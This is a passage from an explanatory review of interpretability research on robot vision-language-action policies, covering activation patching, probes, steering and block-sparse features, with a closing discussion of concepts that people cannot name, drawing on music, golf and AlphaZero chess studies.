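OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. Ties barely affect the result for π0.5 but heavily affect the one for X-VLA, whose rate is only 39.5% with ties counted and the original measure. For GR00T N1.5, the choice of measure matters more than ties, since only 5.6% of cases were ties when the researchers used the gripper's velocity. The figure for SmolVLA combines two experiments. Inserting activations into its action expert gave a rate of 78.6% and sent the arm to the wrong places, while inserting them into the backbone gave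 25.6% and mostly made the arm stall.

As a control, the researchers inserted a random direction of the same size into π0.5. With ties counted, the movement resembled task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 99.6% result therefore depends on what the inserted activations contain.

A high override rate doesn't mean that the arm retraced its path from task A. In a smaller test with π0.5, the rate was 100% with the recorded steps in order and still 87% after the researchers shuffled them. They also compared the shapes of whole paths, which were closer to task A in 87% of 338 episodes but in only 11 of the 24 episodes with long tasks.

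A more basic problem with using this test to rule out concepts is that even a policy that recognised cups perfectly would have to turn "grasp the cup" into a specific movement before the end of the network. Overwriting the last two layers would then impose the movement from task A, just as it did here. When Grant and colleagues also reused the expert's starting random numbers, π0.5 reproduced the recorded action exactly. The test shows that these layers contain a movement for a particular scene, but not how earlier layers selected it.

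### The recorded place on a real arm

The researchers repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. They exchanged activations between two of these tasks, which were putting a soft toy into a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. This time they reused the random numbers.

With the block-stacking activations inserted, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs despite the instruction to move the toy. With the toy-moving activations inserted and the instruction to stack blocks, it switched tasks in 18 of 26 runs, and in the rest it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm switched tasks in none of the 49 runs without an insertion and in one of the 48 runs with a random direction inserted.

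Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials with inserted activations, the arm went to the recorded position. If nothing was there, it closed its gripper on air, and if two blocks had been swapped, it stacked them in the wrong order.

Without the insertion, the same policy reached for the displaced object when the researchers told it to do the task, so it normally used the camera images to locate the object. The recorded activations came from before the move, so they couldn't contain the new position, and nothing later in the network corrected the path. Engineers who control a robot by inserting recorded activations therefore risk sending it to a place rather than an object, but the 50 trials don't show that the policy ignores objects when it runs by itself.

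Even for the inserted movement, it is unclear whether the network encodes the place as fixed coordinates in the workspace or as a position relative to other parts of the scene. Grant and colleagues suggest shifting the entire simulated scene to find out, but they did not try this.

### Instructions that are represented but not used

Grant and colleagues also kept the scene the same and changed the instruction. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%), compared with 86.7% when they told it to do so. Yet a linear classifier trained on the model's activations (a probe) could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy.

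A policy represents a concept if a probe can recover it from the activations, and uses the concept if changing it there changes what the robot does. A probe for negation may succeed only because the word "don't" is enough to identify a negated instruction. Demonstrations show a robot doing what the instruction names, so training probably did little to teach π0.5 what "don't" means.

The result doesn't extend to instructions in general. In an earlier workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues reported that empty instructions left success unchanged and concluded that language is "read but not used". The full study found much larger effects:

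| Model and task set | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| π0.5, Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100% | 96.0% |
| SmolVLA, Object | 89.2% | 0% |

All tasks in the Goal set share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. In the Object set, the scene often reveals the task. Fei and colleagues likewise found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed instructions in that set. But when they named a different object from the same scene, its success rate fell to almost zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object.

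Some of the evidence that policies don't use language may come from a flaw in the testing software. π0.5 succeeded only 1% of the time in LIBERO-PRO's test with new goals. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual software takes the instruction from the file name, which doesn't change with the goal. The robot may therefore have received the old instruction while the software checked for the new goal. In a re-evaluation they cite, π0.5 succeeded 26% of the time when it received the new instruction.

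### Restoring a goal without an instruction

If the last layers hold a movement, a concept of the task should be easier to find earlier in the network. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, which left the robot without a goal. They then computed the average difference in the backbone's activations between runs with the true instruction and runs with the filler, and added it to the activations. For π0.5, adding a single direction at one early layer was enough to restore the goal.

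| Model | True instruction | Filler | Filler and edit | Filler and random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93% | 8% | 75% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 92% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 96% | 2% | 56% | 3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91% | 3% | 93% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 20% | 27% | 20% |

The edit restored the chosen goal in four of the five models, and edits for a different task did not. This shows, more strongly than a probe could, that the backbone in those four models carries goal information that the policy uses to act.

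The researchers computed each edit in the same scene in which they tested it, so an edit for "put the bowl on the stove" could represent the stove or the place where the stove stands. Telling these apart would require computing the edit in one layout and applying it in another where the stove has moved. The experiment also doesn't show whether an edit can override a competing instruction.

### Policies trained on more varied data

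Most of the policies in these tests had been fine-tuned on a narrow set of scenes. Grant and colleagues reduced the fine-tuning data for π0.5 from 1,693 episodes to 168, and the policy followed the inserted task in all 54 episodes either way. That experiment changed the amount of data but not its variety. Grant and colleagues predict that more varied data would make policies harder to override, citing Swann and colleagues' feature study, but they did not test this with their own method. Moving the object would be a better test, since the last layers have to specify a movement in any policy.

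*TinyVLA* (2024) provided early evidence. OpenVLA, trained on a large collection of robot data, handled object positions where a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset consistently failed. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow training more closely in *Breaking Lock-In*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 demonstrations per task, using one instruction for each task, such as "put bread on plate", then moved the objects or changed the instruction. For comparison, they tested π0.5-DROID, a version trained on far more varied demonstrations.

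They also tried two remedies for narrow training. The first adds a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the visual encoder, the part of the network that processes images, close to its original weights. The second acts while the robot moves. The policy computes a movement for the old instruction and one for the new, and the software exaggerates the difference:

v = v_old + w(v_new − v_old)

Suppose the old instruction moves the gripper 10 millimetres to the right and the new one moves it 8. With w = 6, the result is 10 + 6 × (8 − 10) = −2, or 2 millimetres to the left. A small response to the new instruction is then enough to change the direction. The table shows successes in 20 runs:

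| Test | π0.5-DROID | Narrow, exaggeration only | Narrow, penalty only | Narrow, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in new places | 18 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| A different food | 18 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Blocks in reverse order | 18 | 7 | 18 | 19 |
| Left cup instead of right | 11 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Door with a different label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

π0.5-DROID dealt well with displaced food and new objects but less well with "left" and "right". Its failure with the doors may mean only that it couldn't open them. With 20 runs per test, small differences are unreliable, but the gap between 18 and 2 for a different food is too large to be chance.

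The penalty restored much of the lost ability with objects, so the narrowly trained policies had apparently lost it through changes to the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues disagree. They argue that the fault lies later in the network, because their probes still recover the instruction almost perfectly. But identifying the type of instruction doesn't show that a policy can still match words to objects, whereas the penalty changed which objects the robot picked up.

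RageVLA provides the most direct evidence that a policy can use object positions. Its training data contained more than 130,000 simulated runs, almost all with objects and furniture in new places. The policy receives camera information, the instruction, and a list of objects with their positions. Singh and Kanjilal gave each object on the list another object's position but left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A replayed movement would have worked in those layouts, so the policy was following the listed positions.

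When the researchers removed the list, success in the original layouts stayed at 96.5%, because the policy could rely on its other inputs. With swapped objects, it fell from 96.5% to 69%. The researchers changed both the training data and the network's design, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. All these results come from simulation, and the list can contain only the kinds of object that RageVLA learned to detect.

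## Where human names run out

The tests of robot policies so far began with something that people could already name, such as the position of a cup or the word "don't". When an analyst extracts features without choosing concepts first, some of the features are hard to name. People may hear that several clips are alike but have no common word for the likeness. A network may also encode a quantity that varies smoothly, while most names mark categories. In robotics, a direction can improve a policy even though nobody knows what it represents. People's words for movement also cover only part of what their bodies can do.

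### Clips that listeners describe differently

Szojak and Praher (2025), in *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition*, tested whether people can hear and describe what a network has grouped together. The network sorts 30-second pieces of music into four emotions, roughly happiness, anxiety, depression and contentment, with 73% accuracy. Szojak and Praher split the activations of its five layers into directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which L2I applies to spectrograms. Each direction works like a CAV that has no name yet.

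Thirteen people who had learned to play an instrument listened to ten sets of four clips. In three clips of each set, one direction was strongly present, and in the fourth it was as weak as possible. The listeners picked the odd one out and then wrote down what the other three had in common.

Listeners found the odd clip out 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All 13 listeners found it for one direction in the fourth layer, and their descriptions centred on genre. Only 4 of the 13 found it for another direction in the same layer, and their descriptions had no common focus.

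This second result is only weak evidence that listeners lack a word for the direction. Nine of the 13 picked the wrong clip, so the three clips they described included the one that didn't belong. The direction may mix several properties, or it may stand for something people can't hear. Stronger evidence would be a set where nearly everyone finds the odd clip but their descriptions of the other three still differ. The article reports listeners' words for only four of the ten directions, and none of the four fits this pattern.

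The listeners' words also differed from automatic labels. The music collection came with 1,714 acoustic measurements per piece, and Szojak and Praher used some of them to label the directions automatically. Listeners instead called one group of clips "energetic", "loud" and "guitar with distortion", and another "romantic" and "melodic". Labels based on measurements can therefore be accurate but unfamiliar to listeners, whose own words can be vague.

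Timbre is especially hard to put into words. People often borrow words from sight and touch, such as "bright", "warm" and "rough", or name the source of the sound, as in "distorted guitar". Software can roughly measure brightness, but "warm" is harder to tie to a single measurement. People can sometimes use a longer phrase instead, as Singh and colleagues did for music features that have no term in music theory.

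### A quantity cut into pieces

Some quantities, such as "gripper opening", have a single name, but an SAE splits them into several features. Each feature has one fixed direction, and its activity only scales its contribution along that direction. This suits something that is simply more or less present, but it works badly if the activations follow a curve as the quantity changes.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a paper from October, illustrates this with a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. Suppose three activations encode how far a robot's wrist has turned:

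| Turn of the wrist | Activations |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) |
| Quarter turn | (0, 1, 0.25) |
| Half turn | (−1, 0, 0.5) |
| Full turn | (1, 0, 1) |

The amount of turn alone determines where the wrist is on this curve. But a feature that points towards (0, 1, 0.25) matches only a quarter turn. Doubling its activity gives (0, 2, 0.5), which matches no position of the wrist. An SAE therefore needs several features, each covering a short stretch of the curve. A person might name them "wrist at about 90 degrees" and "wrist at about 180 degrees" without noticing that they belong to one quantity. Increasing the first feature's activity would not make the wrist turn further.

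The paper's alternative, a block-sparse featurizer, gives each feature a short list of numbers instead of one:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₙDₙ

Here each zᵢ is a vector of, say, three numbers, and Dᵢ holds three directions. Together they form a block. The length of zᵢ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which value the feature has. The software keeps the blocks with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero, so it would keep (3, 4, 0), with length 5, before (1, 2, 2), with length 3. The whole helix fits into one such block.

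The researchers trained these featurizers on three robot policies, including π0.5 and MolmoAct2, using about 50 million activations per layer. They kept every token separate rather than averaging over tokens, a step that Ahmed and colleagues blame for the large share of memorised features in earlier work. They also trained ordinary SAEs on the same data. For each activation, the featurizer could use about 21 blocks of three numbers, and the SAE about 63 single features.

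One block in MolmoAct2 tracked both how far open the gripper was and which of its two sides an image patch showed. The SAE had a separate feature for each side. In π0.5, one block's activity varied with the gripper's position in space during an episode, although the policy's measurements of the arm are joint angles.

To compare the two methods, the researchers told MolmoAct2 to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. They then edited features to redirect the planned movement to the other object. The edits changed the noun in the instruction, the image patches, or a late token that represents the target position. As a yardstick, the researchers replaced the full activations with those from a run aimed at the other object. If this moved the end of the planned path 10 centimetres and editing the features moved it 8 centimetres in the same direction, the edit recovered 80% of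 the effect. The table shows averages for 52 combinations of scene and instruction that were not used to select the features:

| Edited representation | Blocks needed | Effect recovered | SAE features needed | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Target position | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The SAE did clearly better on image patches, and the other two results were close. A second version of the block method, trained to preserve the policy's actions, reached 88.3% on image patches but did worse than the SAE on the other two. The block count also understates the size of the representation, because each block contains three numbers. Twenty blocks are about 60 numbers, compared with 36 for the SAE.

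Target position is the most continuous of the three, yet one ordinary feature worked almost as well as one block. The test may have been too easy to show a difference, because it only required a jump from one place to another, and a single direction is enough for that. Guiding the arm through a series of intermediate positions would test the helix argument better.

The blocks had a clearer advantage when the robot carried out the whole task. With a fixed edit to the noun, the robot put the other object in a basket in 56 of 60 trials (93.3%) using blocks, compared with 45 (75.0%) using the SAE. But this test involved choosing between objects that have ordinary names, such as an apple and a banana. The evidence that SAEs fragment continuous quantities comes mainly from plots in which several SAE features cover different parts of one block. The researchers say that blocks are not better in every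 respect.

### A useful direction without a name

A direction can be useful even if nobody tries to name it. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) used such directions to improve π0.5 on tasks from LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark with altered scenes. They chose 15 tasks that the policy completed only some of the time, and recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each.

For each task, they trained linear classifiers on activations in the action expert to recognise failure. They labelled a failed run as "failure" from the moment the gripper left the region it had passed through in successful runs. In each layer, they then picked the action token whose classifier worked best on new runs and shifted its activation r along the classifier's direction w:

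r′ = r + sα(‖r‖ ÷ ‖w‖)w

The constant α sets the size of the shift relative to the activation. If r has a length of 20 and α is 0.1, the shift has a length of 2. The sign s is either +1, which moves the activation towards the classifier's failure class, or −1, which moves it towards the success class.

One would expect −1 to work best, but the researchers chose the sign by trial. They tried one sign first and switched to the other if success kept falling as the shift grew. The table shows 6 of the 15 tasks:

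| Task and change to the scene | Unsteered | Steered | Shift, according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate, new surroundings | 32.7% | 96.7% | towards success |
| Milk into basket, new surroundings | 19.3% | 72.7% | towards failure |
| Wine bottle onto cabinet, new surroundings | 17.3% | 68.0% | towards failure |
| Alphabet soup into basket, objects swapped | 39.3% | 90.0% | towards failure |
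| Bowl onto plate, objects swapped | 70.0% | 66.7% | towards failure |
| Bowl between plate and ramekin, new surroundings | 40.7% | 36.7% | towards success |

Across all 15 tasks, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, and 12 tasks improved. Steering in a random direction gave 44.0%, so the gain depends on what the classifiers learned. On a real robot, steering raised successes in two tasks from 18 to 38 out of 100 trials.

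In 6 of the 15 tasks, including three of the four with the largest gains, the chosen shift pointed towards failure, so "failure" would be a misleading name for these directions. Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction represents a property that the policy can have too much or too little of. They also note that a direction can predict failure without causing it. The reversed "+x" feature that Ahmed and colleagues found in π0.5 is a similar case.

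Testing a direction on another task gives some clues about what it represents. The direction for putting the bowl on the plate in new surroundings also helped when the objects had swapped places, raising success from 62% to 86%. In both cases, the robot tended to grasp the bowl inaccurately. But a direction learned where the robot confused alphabet soup with butter reduced success where it confused the soup with salad dressing, from an average of 59% without steering to 46%. Some directions may therefore represent something as narrow as one particular mix-up.

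Someone could test a name such as "soup rather than butter" by changing the objects on the table, but Lei and colleagues left the directions unnamed. The lack of names matters little for improving a policy, but an engineer who doesn't know what a direction represents can't tell in advance whether it will help in a new kitchen or which sign to use, and has to collect new runs to find out.

### Skills that people can't put into words

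People have the same difficulty with their own movements. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into a fall. For a given lean, the curvature of their path must be inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

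Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Someone driving in a nail feels the hammer in their palm but focuses on the nail. A pianist who starts to think about individual fingers may lose track of the piece. On this account, putting a skill into words could even disrupt it.

Psychologists have found that describing a face from memory can make people worse at recognizing it, an effect they call verbal overshadowing. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* reports that people who described a bank robber they had seen in a video were worse at picking out his face afterwards. A meta-analysis and a later large study confirmed the effect.

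For movement, most of the evidence comes from golf. *Novice motor performance* (Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2008 experiment in which Flegal and Anderson asked 80 golfers to putt until they had holed three balls in a row. Half then spent five minutes describing what they had done, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. When they putted again, the more skilled golfers who had described their putting needed twice as many attempts to reach three in a row as those who hadn't. Describing the putts made no significant difference to less skilled golfers. In The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills*, Flegal attributes the harm to a mismatch between memories people can put into words and nonverbal memories for skills.

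Chauvel and colleagues tested this idea on 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned by putting from close to the hole, where they made few errors and had little reason to think about technique. The others started far from the hole, missed often, and tried more strategies. After 160 putts, half of each group wrote about what they had done and the other half solved word puzzles. The table shows how many of 40 putts they holed before and after this break. The final distance of 125 centimetres was harder than the previous one for those who had started close to the hole and easier for those who had started far away.

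| How they learned | During the break | Last practice round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | Described their putting | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| Few errors | Solved word puzzles | 30.6 | 28.9 |
| Many errors | Described their putting | 26.3 | 28.8 |
| Many errors | Solved word puzzles | 24.8 | 30.5 |

Chauvel and colleagues had expected describing to be most likely to harm those who had learned with few errors, since they relied more on skill they couldn't state. But the only significant effect was in the group that had made many errors. They concluded that describing a movement alters knowledge people can already state but leaves unstated skill intact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the explanation for the skilled golfers. The effect was also small. The describers who had made many errors finished only 1.7 putts behind the others, after starting 1.5 ahead.

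*Navon effects in golf performance* found that reading large letters made up of small ones could affect experienced players' putting. If so, a task can interfere with a skill without involving any description of it. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* found no harm when golfers thought aloud while putting, although the researchers had expected skilled players to do worse. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* concludes from what golfers said aloud that skill rests on more refined planning and analysis. In that study, skilled and less skilled players did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they voiced about the mechanics of the stroke. These last two studies recorded speech during the task rather than descriptions given afterwards, so they don't directly replicate the 2008 experiment.

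Research has cast doubt on some related claims about golf and other motor skills. *Expecting to teach a novel golf putting task did not enhance retention* (McKay et al., 2021) failed to replicate a finding that people learn to putt better if they expect to teach the skill. *Reporting bias, not external focus* (McKay, Corson and colleagues) reviewed studies claiming that people learn movements better if they concentrate on a movement's effect, such as the motion of the club, instead of on their bodies, and attributed the apparent benefit to selective reporting. Neither paper tests verbal overshadowing, but both are reasons to be cautious about a single experiment with 80 golfers.

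Chauvel and colleagues provide a little evidence about how much of a skill people can describe, which is a separate question from whether describing the skill harms it. In three minutes, their participants wrote about 50 words on average and mentioned only two or three steps of the putt. Researchers who list concepts for a robot rely on similar descriptions of movement, which may be one reason why MIND's list lacked the stages needed to tell failures apart.

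### Vocabularies can grow

People may later acquire words they now lack. Anderson says in a Medical Xpress article (2009) that describing an experience does no harm to people with a lot of practice at it, so professional golfers may be less affected than the players in the experiment. Chauvel and colleagues cite a similar finding that describing a wine made it harder for people with moderate experience to recognise it later, but had no significant effect on experts, who have the vocabulary to match their palates. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* reports that expertise also matters when people try to recognise a sequence of fencing moves after describing it.

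Musicians and coaches build such vocabularies as part of their work. A musician can name a suspension and point to the note responsible, while an untrained listener only hears a clash. A fencing coach can break up what a beginner sees as one rapid exchange into a lunge, a parry and a riposte. Polanyi discussed a similar case, in which police gave witnesses pictures of facial features to assemble into a face. Witnesses could then communicate much of what they had been unable to say, though he pointed out that they had known it before they had the means to tell it.

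Sometimes the word already exists but a captioning model doesn't use it. The pipeline of Bolaños and colleagues, for example, described wind as a "continuous sound". Inventing a new word is harder, because people have to be able to recognise what it refers to. Most of Szojak and Praher's participants couldn't pick out the odd clip for the hardest direction, and naming that direction won't help them hear it.

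### Chess positions instead of words

People can also learn a concept from examples without being given its name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The concepts came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

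AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along its preferred continuation with those along weaker ones and looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and z⁻ the activation on a weaker line. The search favours a v with few nonzero entries, so that it captures one idea rather than several.

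To select useful concepts, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each direction and checked whether it did better on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct those directions at least as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

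| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. In one puzzle, nearly any player would move the bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to that square. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king, which later allows a queen sacrifice. The researchers tried to describe the underlying concept but warned that their description might be incomplete.

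The study was small, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. No comparison group studied AlphaZero games unrelated to the concepts, so the grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for surprising moves. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero. It learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept, which suggests that the examples taught something specific, at least to a network.

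Other chess programs may contain more concepts of this kind. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that players have no names for, or may encode the familiar ones in a form harder to detect.

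Chess is well suited to learning from examples. A diagram shows the complete position, each turn has a limited number of legal moves, and grandmasters can take as long as they need to work out why a move is good. A robot's grasp depends on force, friction and timing, which a picture doesn't show. The grandmasters also had decades of experience with the same game, while an engineer has never controlled a gripper through π0.5's joint commands. The chess results therefore don't show that engineers could learn a movement concept from examples.

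### Plots and measurements

An engineer may understand a feature better from a plot than from a name. In the October paper on block-sparse features, each point in a plot represents one token, positioned by the three numbers in a block. The researchers coloured the points by quantities such as the gripper's opening or the camera's position. In one plot for MolmoAct2, the points formed three loops that merged into one tail, and the colours showed that the robot's measurements were in order along the curves. "Robot state" would be a correct name for this block, but only the plot shows how one value leads to the next.

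Such plots still depend on quantities that people know how to measure. The researchers could colour the points by gripper opening because the recordings included it. If a block tracked something that no sensor had recorded, the plot would show a shape but not its meaning. The curves in Acero and Li's trotting model avoid this problem because they relate known quantities to each other.

Measurements can also be more precise than a name. One block in π0.5 seemed to represent recovery from a failed grasp. It was active in 56 of 81 moments that the researchers had labelled as recovery and in none of 25 moments from successful grasps. They used its activity to find similar moments in the training recordings, which the name "failure recovery" alone would not have been enough to identify. They then trained a new policy that did not learn from the actions at those moments, which made up less than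 1.4% of the data. When someone closed the new policy's gripper too early, it took much longer to reopen than with normal training (12.9 seconds instead of 3.1 in the paper's table, but 14.3 instead of 1.9 in its text). The new policy still completed every ordinary task.

### Must an explanation be sayable?

Researchers disagree about whether something without a name can explain a decision. Szojak and Praher write that extracted concepts have no meaning until people label them. Ahmed and colleagues likewise build their robot diagnoses only from features whose names still fit on new runs. Schut and colleagues argue instead that any description in words will resemble concepts people already have, because words are tied to existing ideas. A new concept might need a new word, and until there is one, people can learn the concept from examples. Mertes and colleagues make a similar case for counterfactual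 images in medicine.

One argument for describing concepts in words is that the description can be tested. If an analyst says that a classifier relies on laughter, anyone can remove the laughter and check. A set of similar clips contains no explicit claim to test, and two people may hear different things in it without noticing that they disagree. Words are also easier to pass on. A patient who asks why software classified their voice as disordered needs an answer they can repeat to another doctor, and an investigator reporting on a robot accident can't assume that every reader has studied the same videos.

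But an explanation without words can also fail a test. The grandmasters could have failed to improve on the new puzzles, and Szojak and Praher's listeners could have failed to find the odd clips. Both tests measured whether people could apply what they had learned to new cases, without having to describe it. An engineer who can predict from a plot when a gripper will slip has learned something about the policy, even if they can share it only by showing a colleague the plot.

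Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the explanation is for. People may not need words to predict or repair a network's behaviour, but they usually do to justify a decision to someone else. RoboIRS doesn't yet serve either purpose. Its directions improve the policy, but Lei and colleagues didn't test whether knowing them helps a person predict what the robot will do.

Szojak and Praher's listening test could be adapted to movement to check whether engineers lack a word for a direction or can't recognize it. They would watch three rollouts in which the direction is strongly active and one in which it is not, pick the odd one out, and describe what the others share. If they picked correctly but their descriptions differed, they would lack a shared word for the direction. If they couldn't pick the odd one out, the direction would not yet mean anything to them, even if it had a name.
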